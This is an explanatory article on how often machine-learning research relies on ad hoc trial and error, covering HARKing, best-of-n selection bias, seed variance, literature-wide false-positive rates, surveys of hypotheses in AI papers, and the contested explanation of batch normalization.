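# Trial and error in AI research papers: how common it is and how far the results can be trusted

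## Ad hoc trials and tested hypotheses

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Research in the field is mostly experimental. A researcher changes something about how a program learns, runs the program, and compares its score with an existing method's. Researchers can seldom predict from theory what a given change will do to a large system, so trying it is often the only way to find out.

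In an ad hoc trial, a researcher tries a change to see whether the score improves, without first predicting the result. In a test of a hypothesis, the researcher states a claim before the experiment and names a result that would count against it. Both can produce the same number in a results table. How far a reader can trust that number depends on how many things the researcher tried, how much scores vary by chance, and what the researcher claims based on it.

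### One idea, two papers

Suppose a team is working on a neural network that sorts news articles by topic. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes step by step. The existing method, called the baseline, sorts 80.0% of articles correctly on a benchmark, which is a shared dataset with a fixed scoring rule. Someone suggests adding a little random noise during training to the numbers that represent each word, but nobody has a firm view of what this will do.

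The team must choose how much noise to add and the learning rate, the size of each training step. Settings like these, which the researcher chooses and the program does not learn, are called hyperparameters. Five noise levels and four learning rates make 20 variants, and the team trains each one once. Every run also has a random seed, a number that sets its random elements, such as the starting weights. One complete set of choices (method, settings, data split and seed) is called a configuration. The 20 scores range from 79.4 to 80.6. The published table has two rows, 80.0 for the baseline and 80.6 for the new method, and omits the other 19 runs.

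The team tried 20 configurations of the new method but only one of the baseline. It also scored all 20 on the same data it used for the reported results. Good practice is to choose between configurations on a validation set and then measure the winner once on a separate test set. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019) suspect that most deep-learning research in effect uses the test set for both steps, though this is their expectation and not a count.

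Then the team writes its introduction, which begins with the hypothesis that moderate noise keeps the network from memorising rare words. The team formed this hypothesis only after seeing the scores. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice of presenting such a hypothesis as if it had come before the results HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe a common form of it in machine learning, in which researchers test various ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising. Gencoglu and colleagues use the field's joke name for the process, "grad student descent", after gradient descent, the algorithm that trains networks. Students modify a baseline until they get a publishable result, then come up with an explanation. Lange, Wilcke and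 colleagues (2025), in *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, note that hindsight bias can produce HARKing without anyone intending it. Whether or not it is intentional, HARKing leads readers to believe that the hypothesis passed a test it could have failed.

Suppose a second team takes up the same idea. It writes down in advance that the winning noise level will raise accuracy by half a point, averaged over eight seeds. It will compare the method with a baseline that gets an equal tuning budget, on a collection of articles that nobody used in forming the idea. The team chose eight seeds using a standard formula. Detecting a true difference Δ nine times in ten, at the usual 5% threshold, takes about 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)² runs per method, where σ is the standard deviation of repeated runs (roughly, their typical distance from their average). With σ at 0.3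 points and Δ at 0.5, this rounds up to eight. The team also commits to treating the prediction as failed if the average gain is below 0.3 points.

The first team carried out an exploratory study, which looks for patterns or promising methods and so generates hypotheses. The second carried out a confirmatory study, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance on data that weren't used to form it. Lange and colleagues describe a trade-off in which exploration aims at sensitivity, so as not to miss anything that might work, while confirmation aims at specificity, so as to rule out what only seemed to work. Merely repeating an exploratory experiment does not make it confirmatory. In *Position*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue that most empirical machine-learning research is exploratory but is presented as confirmatory. They also concede that the two are ends of a continuum, and that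 machine learning may be too young a science for strictly confirmatory research.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) went through both stages in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a project that further trained existing language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they compared datasets and training recipes using single runs, and took each difference in score to show which was better. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three scores they had for it were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been interpreting, which invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

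They also tested a prediction they had recorded in advance, that training examples selected for well-structured reasoning would beat a random selection of the same size by more than 2 points. The difference was half a point. This is only weak evidence against the prediction because the experiment was too small to test it well, even though they had stated it first. With their estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 100 runs per method by the formula above, and they could not run even the 11 needed to detect their largest effect.

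### Three claims behind one number

The invented team could use its bold 80.6 to support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that this configuration scored higher than the baseline on this benchmark. It concerns one trained network with its weights fixed. The score itself is most of the evidence, and a significance test addresses the remaining question of whether a different sample of test articles would have reversed the order.

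A claim that one method is generally better than another covers all the networks the methods might produce, with other seeds and on other data, while a claim that one network is better covers only the networks compared. In *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, Reimers and Gurevych (2018) used one method to train 100,000 networks on each of seven text-labelling tasks, changing only the seed. They then split the networks into two equal groups and compared the groups as if they came from different methods. A test with a 5% threshold should have reported a significant difference in about 5% of the comparisons, but it did so in 11% to 34% of them, depending on the task. When they instead compared the best of 50 runs from each group, chosen on validation data, the figure was still between 9% and 29%. The significance test was working correctly, because one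 network often was better than the other even though the same method had produced both.

A claim about a method therefore needs many seeds, several datasets, a baseline tuned as carefully as the method, and a definition of "better". In *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) list "our method outperforms all baselines" as a common pitfall because it is often too vague for any result to contradict. They ask authors to specify where, how and why the method should work.

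Explaining why a method works is a further step. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that authors often present speculation as explanation, and that they credit gains to the wrong component. The usual check for the second fault is an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of the method and measure how much of the gain disappears. The invented team could keep its best learning rate and switch the noise off. If the score stayed at 80.6, the gain came from the learning rate. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a case in which a series of improvements credited to new network designs turned out to come from better hyperparameter tuning, and an old design, properly tuned, outperformed all the new ones.

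But an ablation shows only which component a gain depends on, not why that component helps. If removing the noise removes the gain, the noise matters, but the explanation about rare words is still untested. To test it, the team would need a prediction that does not also follow from other explanations, such as that the gain will be concentrated in articles full of rare words.

A result can be repeatable while its explanation is wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a loss of 3 points on commonsense questions in all 12 fine-tuned models they compared, which looked like a typical case of a network forgetting old skills. When they put the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The models still had the ability but expressed it badly in long free-form answers.

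### How much luck adds

We can estimate how much of the invented paper's 0.6-point gain could be chance by assuming the worst case for its idea, in which the noise has no effect, all 20 variants are equally good, and their scores differ only by luck. We also assume that the luck is independent from one variant to the next and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Let F(x) be the probability that a single score falls below x. The probability that all n scores fall below x is F(x)ⁿ, which is smaller. The best of n scores is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed x, for any x in the range of possible scores, so its average must be higher. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) contains a short proof that this holds for any distribution with some spread. For the normal distribution, the average excess is as follows.

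| Equally good variants tried | Average excess of the best over the common mean | Excess if σ is 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 σ | 0.35 points |
| 10 | 1.54 σ | 0.46 points |
| 20 | 1.87 σ | 0.56 points |
| 100 | 2.51 σ | 0.75 points |

The best of twenty useless variants thus shows an average "gain" of 0.56 points, nearly all of the gain the invented paper reported. This is the selection effect, the upward bias from reporting the best of several noisy results. The bias grows quickly at first and then slows, with five tries giving 0.35 points and the next 95 adding only 0.4.

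A standard deviation of 0.3 points is realistic for a current language model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, a standard deviation of about 0.25. Single benchmarks can be noisier than averages over several. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues tracked 1-billion-parameter models over the last 30 saved snapshots of training, and accuracy on one set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points. If those scores were independent draws from a bell curve, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.4.

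Reporting the best of several runs is sometimes justified. Someone who plans to train 20 networks and use the best one has good reason to estimate how well the best of 20 will perform. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) accepts that use and proposes correcting the comparison by estimating the expected best of n runs for every method, with the same n for all. In the invented example, a baseline with 20 runs would on average gain the same 0.56 points, so the spurious improvement would disappear.

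The assumption of independence needs care, as Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found when they audited their own work. Their automated model-building tool had apparently come first on 57.1% of 513 datasets against two established competitors. It had been keeping the best of dozens of test-set scores. In a corrected rerun on some of the datasets they recorded both the honest score and the score that the old rule would have picked. The bias averaged 0.27 accuracy points at the largest search size, against an upper bound of 1.30 that they had calculated from the number of candidates and the size of the test set. (They put most of the tool's lost lead down to a different fault, that it had used more computing time than its rivals.)

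Part of that fivefold gap comes from how they defined the bias, which they measured against a candidate that was already well chosen. The rest arises because all the candidates faced the same test examples. An easy batch of examples raises every score together, without helping any candidate overtake another. So the σ in the table has to be the scatter between runs on one fixed test set, as it is in the invented paper. Using the larger uncertainty that comes from sampling the test examples would exaggerate the effect.

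### What this does to a literature

A false win occurs when a change that does nothing still produces a result good enough to announce. If a single try has a 5% chance of a false win, 20 independent tries have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated how such rates affect a whole body of published results. He was writing about biomedicine, but briefly mentioned artificial intelligence as an area where methods were still experimental and researchers reported only the "best" results. If researchers have 100 ideas, of which ten truly help, and give each one planned test with a 5% false-win rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they will announce on average 8 real wins and 4.5 false ones. About 64% of the announced wins are then real (the match with the previous 64% is a coincidence).

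If they try each idea in 20 variants and announce any success, the real share drops to 15%. Even if they detect every real effect, they announce 10 real wins and about 58 false ones. Ioannidis derived a formula for 20 independent teams that each test the same idea once, and it gives the same 15%, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the tries are spread over 20 laboratories or happen in one.

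These percentages depend heavily on the guess that one idea in ten is good. If half of all ideas were good, the percentages would be 94% with one planned test and 61% with 20 tries. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that Ioannidis's model is partly circular, because its assumptions remove most of a study's value as evidence before the calculation begins. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* criticizes the model for treating every hypothesis as either true or false. This is a limitation in machine learning, where most changes probably have some effect, if only a small one.

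So 15% is not a reliable estimate for the field. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, and the 5% rate for a single try may be too low. In Reimers and Gurevych's experiment, the rate is 5% to 17% even when counting only the half of the spurious differences that would favour a new method.

*Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) argues that replication raises the share of findings that are true. In the example with 68 announced wins, suppose each is tested once more, with a 5% chance of passing a false win and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. About 8 of the 10 real wins pass, along with about 3 of the 58 false ones, so the share of wins that are real rises from 15% to 73%.

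### Why trial and error is still worth doing

That calculation also supports the use of ad hoc trials. The 20-variant search let through many bad ideas but missed none of the good ones, and one planned test per candidate then removed most of the bad ones. Lange and colleagues observe that hypotheses usually come from exploration. The problem arises when an author presents the output of the search as if it had already passed the test. Bell and Kampman therefore ask researchers to keep preliminary experiments and distinguish them clearly from confirmatory ones. Pre-registration, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and analysis before the results are known, lets outsiders see that distinction.

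Exploration proved useful in the Greek project. Once Kirouane and Petrocheilos knew that their accuracy scores were mostly noise, they looked for a result that was consistent across seeds, and found one in the language of the models' reasoning. Given a Greek question, the original models wrote their reasoning in Greek in none of 1,000 cases. After training, every model did so more than 97% of the time. Picking the best run could not plausibly produce a change that large.

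Smaller effects can survive selection too, provided they are large relative to the noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining*, the 3-billion-parameter model gained from a first phase of training on artificial strings of brackets. The configuration that got extra seeds was the one with the largest gain at that size, so one would expect the gain to shrink if it had been lucky. Over three seeds the gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a gain of 1.8 is six standard deviations, and a single draw from a bell curve lands that far above its mean about once in a billion. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) likewise shows in theory that selection bias builds up while the candidates are close together and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead.

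However, "large" has to mean large relative to measured scatter, and real scatter does not always follow a bell curve. One of the three identical Greek runs dropped by nearly 8 points. If that run had been the baseline, almost any change would have looked like a large improvement.

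## How many papers state a hypothesis: the surveys since 1990

Several surveys have examined large samples of AI papers to see how researchers support their claims. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) classified papers from the 1990 meeting of AAAI, one of the field's main general conferences. *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018) did the same for four meetings of AAAI and its international counterpart, IJCAI. *NIPS* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) assessed papers from the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference then known as NIPS. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst) searched the papers of ICLR 2017, a deep-learning conference, for statistical terms. *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* (Bouthillier and Varoquaux,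 2020) asked authors how they had run their experiments.

Only Cohen, and later Gundersen and Kjensmo, looked for hypotheses. The others either counted things that sometimes accompany a hypothesis, such as a statistical comparison, or asked about tuning.

| Survey | Sample | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | 150 papers, AAAI 1990 | Hypotheses or predictions that go beyond "our technique works", in one reader's judgement | 25 papers (17%) |
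| Gundersen and Kjensmo | 400 papers, AAAI and IJCAI 2013–2016, of which 325 empirical | Explicit mention of a hypothesis; of a research question | About 5%; 6% |
| Király and colleagues | 121 supervised-learning papers, NeurIPS 2017 | Formal comparison of methods; confidence intervals; state-of-the-art baseline | 3%; 32%; 55% |
| *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* | 194 papers, ICLR 2017 | Terms from hypothesis testing; the phrase "confidence interval" | 11 papers (6%); 11 papers (6%) |
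| Bouthillier and Varoquaux | Authors at NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 who replied (36% and 49%) | Tuning habits, by the authors' own account | Typically fewer than 50 model fits |

### What counts as a hypothesis

For Cohen's survey, one person read 150 of the conference's 160 papers, leaving out those that were hard to understand or classify. In almost all of them the authors claimed, openly or by implication, that their technique solved some problem. Cohen did not count this as a hypothesis, even where the authors called it one. He also did not count worst-case calculations of computing time, because they cannot be used to predict the ordinary case. A paper qualified only if its authors had some reason for experimenting besides showing that their technique worked. In one qualifying paper, the authors predicted that adding a certain kind of learned shortcut would degrade a program's performance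 exponentially as its rules became more nonlinear.

By this standard, 25 papers contained a hypothesis or prediction. In 18, the authors probed their results, for instance by running a follow-up experiment to find out why a technique had worked. Eight papers contained an unexpected result and four contained a negative one.

The 17% probably understates how often experimenters had a hypothesis, because much of AI in 1990 was not experimental. Only 63 of the papers described trials beyond a single worked example, and at most 25 of those, or 40%, stated a hypothesis. Cohen also conceded that the conference's page limits might have kept the best work away. A more serious weakness is that nobody checked the reader's judgements. Cohen was not confident that another person would have classified the papers in much the same way, and asked for volunteers to find out.

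Cohen thought hypotheses were scarce because some researchers built large systems without a formal model from which to derive predictions. To compare them with researchers who did use models, Cohen pooled four features (hypotheses, probing, unexpected results and negative results) under the name "expectations", because most were too rare to analyse separately. At least one of the four appeared in 22% of the model-centred papers, 11% of the system-centred ones, and five of the eight papers that mixed both approaches. Cohen reported a significant difference (p < 0.01), but most of it comes from the eight mixed papers. Without them, the same test on Cohen's figures gives a p-value of about 0.13. The idea that models help researchers make predictions is plausible, but these data support it only weakly.

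Gundersen and Kjensmo chose a rule that leaves less to judgement. According to *Research method in AI* (Kjensmo, 2017), the master's thesis behind their paper, Kjensmo searched each file for words including "hypothesis", "prediction" and "research question", read the context of every match, and recorded whether the authors had really stated one. Each paper took an estimated 10 to 12 minutes. Checking the context was necessary because "prediction" is the usual word for a machine-learning model's output, and "hypothesis" in learning theory can mean a function that a program might learn. Gundersen and Kjensmo acknowledged that people could dispute the rule, but defended it as quick and objective and argued that authors ought to state such things explicitly anyway.

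Gundersen's later essay, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, gives the two percentages in words. Kjensmo's thesis gives a slightly different figure, between 1% and 5% for each of hypotheses, predictions, research methods and research questions, because it calculates its percentages from all 400 papers. The figures agree if nearly all the papers that stated one of these items were empirical, since 6% of the 325 empirical papers is about 20, and 20 is 5% of 400. About 50 of the papers from 2013 came from an earlier survey and were not a random sample, but this matters less than the coding rule.

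The same search found the word "contribution", used in the relevant sense, in 46.8% of papers, but Kjensmo noticed that almost all the papers described a contribution. The search therefore missed about half of them. If it missed hypotheses at the same rate, the true share of papers with a hypothesis would be around 10%. It could be higher, since authors may well leave a hypothesis implicit more often than they leave out their contribution.

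A literal search for Kjensmo's terms, "hypothesis" and "prediction", would find only one of the four passages that Cohen quotes as examples of hypotheses and predictions, the one that begins "Hypothesis 1". In the other three, the authors write that a result "leads us to hypothesize", that their account "predicts" something, and that one might expect an outcome which, surprisingly, does not occur. The two surveys used different rules, and AI research changed a great deal between them, so the drop from 17% in 1990 to 5% in 2013–2016 is not evidence that hypotheses became rarer.

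Both surveys also give credit for a hypothesis without checking whether the experiment could have counted against it. Gundersen and Kjensmo's own work shows why this matters. They hypothesised that AI researchers documented their experiments too poorly for others to reproduce them, and that documentation had improved in recent years. A search for the word "hypothesis" would give full credit to both Kjensmo's thesis, which concludes that their survey does not support the claim of improvement, and the pair's conference paper, which concludes from the same survey that it does. Of the six metrics in the conference paper, one rose significantly, from 0.21 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other five showed no clear improvement. Gundersen and Kjensmo had predicted that a larger share of results would be reproducible at the later conferences, but had not chosen in advance which metric would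 test this.

### Counts of statistical evidence

Király and colleagues instead checked whether each paper contained the steps needed to conclude that a new method is useful, namely an experiment, a comparison with suitable baselines, and some check on whether chance could explain the difference. They did not check whether the authors had carried out these steps correctly. They covered only supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, and excluded methods meant only for data that do not fit into a table, such as time series.

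All but one of the 121 papers included a test on real-world data. In 66 the authors compared their method with a state-of-the-art baseline, and in another 40 with what the reviewers considered a reasonable alternative. Confidence intervals, ranges expressing the uncertainty of a score, appeared in 39 papers, but the authors never explained or cited how they had calculated them. Only 4 of 120 papers contained a formal comparison between methods, such as a significance test.

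This was the most careful of the surveys. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. Király and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and treated anything below 0.4 as poor. On whether a paper included a state-of-the-art baseline, the three pairs of reviewers scored 0.32, 0.39 and 0.67. Some reviewers accepted a widely used baseline without justification and others did not, so the 55% figure is uncertain. On formal comparisons, two pairs scored 0.67 and 0.79, but the other scored only 0.19. Only four of the 120 papers were counted as having formal comparisons, so a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot, and such comparisons would still be rare even if a few papers were misclassified.

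The ICLR count is much cruder. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst converted the 194 accepted papers to plain text and searched them with the program grep. They found a heading containing "experiment" in 174 papers, so most of the work was at least partly empirical. Eleven papers contained one of nine terms related to hypothesis testing, such as "p-value", "t-test" or "Wilcoxon", and a different eleven contained "confidence interval". Bajgar and colleagues warn that these counts may be upper bounds, since authors can mention a test without using one. The counts could also be too low, because grep normally searches line by line and would miss a phrase that breaks across two lines.

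Király and colleagues found confidence intervals in 32% of the papers they surveyed, five times the share in the ICLR count, although both sets of papers come from 2017 and from similar conferences. Different subject matter may explain some of the gap. The methods also differ, since a reader can recognise an interval printed after a score, while the word search finds only papers that use the phrase. Such a large gap between two counts of apparently the same thing is a good reason not to infer trends from surveys with different rules.

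Király and colleagues conclude that practice has probably become worse. They found a formal comparison of methods in 3% of papers, whereas an earlier review by Demšar of papers from ICML, another machine-learning conference, between 1999 and 2003 found one in up to 53% of papers in some years. They also point out that Demšar counted some naive methods of comparison. Counting only papers with t-tests lowers Demšar's figures to between 4% and 16%, so any decline would be much smaller.

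Running a significance test is not the same as testing a hypothesis in the sense used here. A researcher can run one after trying 20 configurations and choosing the best. A researcher can also predict that removing one component will make an effect disappear, see it disappear completely, and never calculate a p-value. Counts of significance tests, including a count in medical imaging, show whether authors tried to rule out chance as an explanation for their published results, but not what they expected beforehand.

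### How much authors say they tune

Bouthillier and Varoquaux come closest to counting trials, because they surveyed researchers instead of relying on papers. According to Varoquaux's summary of the survey, the vast majority of authors with empirical work had tuned their hyperparameters, typically three to five of them. Almost half had done so by hand. Most of those who automated the process used grid search, in which a program tries every combination from a fixed list of values. They typically trained the model fewer than 50 times to explore the possible settings. Most had also tuned their baselines, which usually numbered about four, and they typically reported four results for each model on each task.

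Tuning by hand usually means running a configuration, looking at the score, changing something and running it again, so it is mostly ad hoc trials. If half of the authors at two leading conferences work this way, such trials are a normal part of producing a machine-learning paper. This is not a fault in itself, because someone testing a hypothesis fixed in advance must also choose a learning rate somehow.

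If 50 fits differed only by chance and a researcher picked the best one and reported its score on the same data, that score would on average be 2.25 standard deviations too high. Tuning the baselines equally hard would cancel much of this advantage, but it's unclear from the summary whether both sides got the same tuning budget. Four results per model are also few. By the formula given earlier, four independent runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more. Selection alone could therefore produce an advantage about as large as the smallest real difference such an experiment can reliably detect.

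These are authors' own estimates, and more than half of the authors approached did not reply. Those who did may have had more careful habits. People are also unlikely to remember exactly how many times they adjusted a setting by hand several months earlier. The questions concerned the tuning of methods that ended up in a published paper, so a researcher who tried six other ideas and gave up on them could answer every question truthfully without mentioning them.

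### Why none of this is a count of ad hoc trials

A paper produced entirely by trial and error could get good marks in all three surveys. The first invented team from the previous section published the best of its 20 configurations and made up a hypothesis afterwards. Cohen's reader would probably have credited its paper with a hypothesis, and so would Kjensmo if the team had used the word "hypothesis". Király and colleagues would have recorded a state-of-the-art baseline if the existing method was a recognised one, and a formal comparison too if the team had added a significance test.

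A word search can also miss real hypotheses. A researcher may design an experiment around a definite expectation but write it up in the field's usual style, as a method followed by a table of results, without stating the expectation.

The most common claim is that a new method beats the baseline. Cohen excluded bare assertions of success, with good reason, because counting them would have made almost every paper a test of a hypothesis. But the second invented team made this kind of claim and chose in advance both the test and the result that would refute it. Lange and colleagues hold that a confirmatory study needs either statistical inference or clearly defined objective criteria, and the team had both. So "our method beats the baseline" can be a tested hypothesis or a promotional claim, depending on when the researchers wrote it down and whether they specified what would refute it. Readers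 usually cannot tell either from a finished paper.

Failed trials are even harder to find. Four of Cohen's 150 papers reported negative results, and it is hard to believe that the researchers behind the other 146 had no failures. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst looked at more than ten papers reporting results on one reading-comprehension benchmark, the Children's Book Test. Most gave only the score of the best single model and left out the total number of experiments. Without that number, readers cannot work out how large the selection effect might be.

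None of the five surveys counts unreported trials. Counting them would require starting with research projects instead of papers, because abandoned projects produce no papers. A workable study would follow a random sample of projects from the first day. Software would log the date, settings and score of every training run. Before each run, the researchers would write down what they expected, or that they had no expectation. At the end, two people who did not know the outcomes would independently sort the runs into ad hoc trials and tests of a stated prediction.

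A study that asked researchers to write down what they expected before every run would first need to define a trial. A sweep over 20 learning rates could count as one trial or 20, and a run repeated because of a programming error perhaps should not count at all. Having to write down expectations would also probably lead researchers to form more of them, which would distort the results. Existing logs would avoid that problem where laboratories keep them. They could be used to count the runs behind each published number, but not to identify which runs tested an unrecorded prediction.

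Language models could greatly reduce the work of reading papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used one to count errors in published AI papers. Counting hypotheses in the same way could cover many thousands of papers, including those published after 2020, the date of the newest papers in the five surveys. The count would still need a coding rule that human readers agree on, and Király and colleagues found agreement hard to reach even on what a state-of-the-art baseline is. It would also miss any failed runs that the papers left out.

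### Exploratory work in confirmatory form

Herrmann and colleagues argue that most empirical machine-learning research is exploratory but presented as confirmatory. They base this on the typical paper, not on a count of papers. In such a paper, researchers introduce a method and show that it outperforms existing ones on several datasets. Herrmann and colleagues call inventing the method "method-developing" exploratory research, and in their view the comparison only looks like confirmation. They distinguish this from "insight-oriented" exploratory research, which aims to understand how learning systems behave and need not improve any score.

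Herrmann and colleagues give several reasons why the comparison cannot confirm much. Researchers often use few datasets, and may have chosen ones that suit the new method. They also know their own method much better than its competitors, so they get better results from it. The paper cites a study of methods for predicting survival times, by researchers who had no new method to promote. Almost any method, including a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the datasets, the performance measure and the way of combining results. A deeper difficulty is that generalising from some datasets to others requires knowing what population of datasets they represent, and usually nobody has defined one.

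The surveys fit well with the claim that trial and error is common in AI research. If most of the work were confirmatory, hypotheses should be easy to find, but they are not, even on a generous reading of Gundersen and Kjensmo's figures. Their survey is better evidence than Cohen's because it covered only empirical papers, while Cohen's sample included a lot of theory.

The second half, about presentation, is less straightforward. The surveys found few hypotheses or significance tests, whereas one would expect many of both if authors routinely presented exploration as hypothesis testing. HARKing in the strict sense, where authors invent an explicit hypothesis afterwards, cannot be very common if so few papers contain an explicit hypothesis. The argument works better if the confirmatory part lies in the conclusion, where authors claim that their method is superior in general and not just in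 the runs they made. Cohen found an assertion of success in almost every paper. If we treat these assertions as hypotheses, nearly all papers contain one, and nearly all the published hypotheses turn out to be right. Researchers cannot guess that well, so it is more likely that they kept adjusting their methods until something worked, or did not publish when nothing did. The surveys cannot separate these two explanations.

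Herrmann and colleagues list many retests in which earlier conclusions failed. The list doesn't show how often conclusions hold up, and they say openly that the proportion of the literature that is unreliable is unknown. They also would not treat the low share of papers with formal comparisons (3%) as the main problem. Researchers disagree about whether conferences should require statistical tests, and Herrmann and colleagues warn that routinely adding a test to a biased experiment contributes little. They would rather see more replication studies and more neutral comparisons of existing methods, run by people about equally familiar with all of them.

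Herrmann and colleagues want exploratory work to be recognised. They agree with Nakkiran and Belkin, who complained earlier that reviewers expect purely experimental papers to offer a better score on some application or a theoretical justification. Researchers who have found something interesting but can offer neither have an incentive to present it as a winning method. Herrmann and colleagues therefore ask conferences and journals to encourage exploratory papers, for example with special tracks or keywords, while still accepting them in the main programme so that they are not treated as second-class work. This would let authors label their work as exploratory but would not require a label on every paper. Eimer and colleagues want researchers to decide for themselves, early in a project, whether their work is exploratory or confirmatory. They advise those who choose confirmation to then check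 that they can test their hypothesis in practice and not only in theory.

Herrmann and colleagues themselves see exploration and confirmation as ends of a continuum, so a choice between two labels fits their view poorly. They point to a finer scale that Heinze and colleagues proposed for biostatistics, modelled on the phases of drug trials. In phase I, researchers propose a method and give reasons why it should work. In phase II they test it in a narrow setting, and in phase III across a wider range of settings. By the end of phase IV they understand the method well enough to know when to prefer it to others and where it fails. Most papers that introduce a method and try it on a few benchmarks would belong in phase II, where they would not be expected to show that the method is better in general.

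## Batch normalization and changes to the transformer

Researchers rarely wait to use a method until it reaches phase IV on Heinze and colleagues' scale, when it is well understood. Batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a neural network during training, became standard in deep-learning models within about three years of its publication in 2015. Although the method remained effective, an experiment in 2018 contradicted the accepted explanation of why it worked.

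### A fast method and its explanation

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer works on the previous layer's output. At each training step, the program processes a small batch of examples, measures the network's error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added an operation inside the layers. Take one of the numbers that a layer computes, called an activation. It has a different value x for each example in the batch, and these values have a mean μ and a variance v. The operation replaces each x with y, in two steps:

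x̂ = (x − μ) / √(v + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

The values x̂ have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the batch. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other weights, so it can undo the normalization where that helps. After training, the network uses fixed averages for μ and v, so its output for one image does not depend on which other images are in the batch.

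Ioffe and Szegedy noted that every training step changes the early layers, which changes the inputs of the later layers, so the later layers must keep readjusting. They called this change in the distribution of activations "internal covariate shift", and argued that holding the mean and variance steady would reduce it and speed up training. By their account, the idea came before the experiment, so batch normalization was not simply an ad hoc trial.

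Batch normalization did speed up training. The baseline was Inception, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. It took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding batch normalization alone cut that to 13.3 million. Combining it with a learning rate five times higher and six other adjustments cut it to 2.1 million, which is the source of the "14 times fewer" steps in the paper's abstract.

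There was much less evidence for the explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to read handwritten digits and found that the distribution of one "typical" activation was steadier over time with batch normalization. They also said they had "verified that the reduction in internal covariate shift" allows deep networks to train with the sigmoid, an older activation function that usually makes training difficult. But that experiment compared training with and without batch normalization, and did not vary the shift separately. They correctly predicted faster training, though any explanation in which batch normalization helps would lead to the same prediction.

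Lipton and Steinhardt use this paper as their main example of speculation presented as explanation. They accept speculation that is labelled as such, because it conveys useful intuitions. But they argue that Ioffe and Szegedy described internal covariate shift as a technical fact without specifying how to measure a change in distribution, which left the claim too vague to be true or false. Others then repeated it. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with having "identified an important problem", and Lipton and Steinhardt quote another paper that calls the problem well known. As a better model, they point to the paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In that paper, a comparison between dropout and sexual reproduction appears only in a section headed "Motivation". Lipton and Steinhardt also list cases from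 Steinhardt's own papers, including a claim, unsupported by any experiment, about what makes a system easy to attack.

### Putting the shift back

If batch normalization works by reducing the shift, restoring the shift should remove the benefit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by training three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One version had no batch normalization, one had it, and one had it with random noise after each batch normalization layer. The noise had a non-zero mean, and its mean and spread changed at every training step, so the next layer's inputs kept shifting.

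These inputs were less stable in the noisy network than in the plain network, which had no batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized network, and both did much better than the plain one. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the plain network, it could not train at all.

Defenders of the original explanation could object that the mean and variance of the inputs are the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of shift. It uses the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the loss fastest. They computed the gradient for one layer, updated all the earlier layers, and computed it again. A large difference means that the layer's task has shifted. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had more shift than networks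 without it. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer network with no activation functions, which had almost no shift without batch normalization. When batch normalization was added, the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated, but the network still performed far better.

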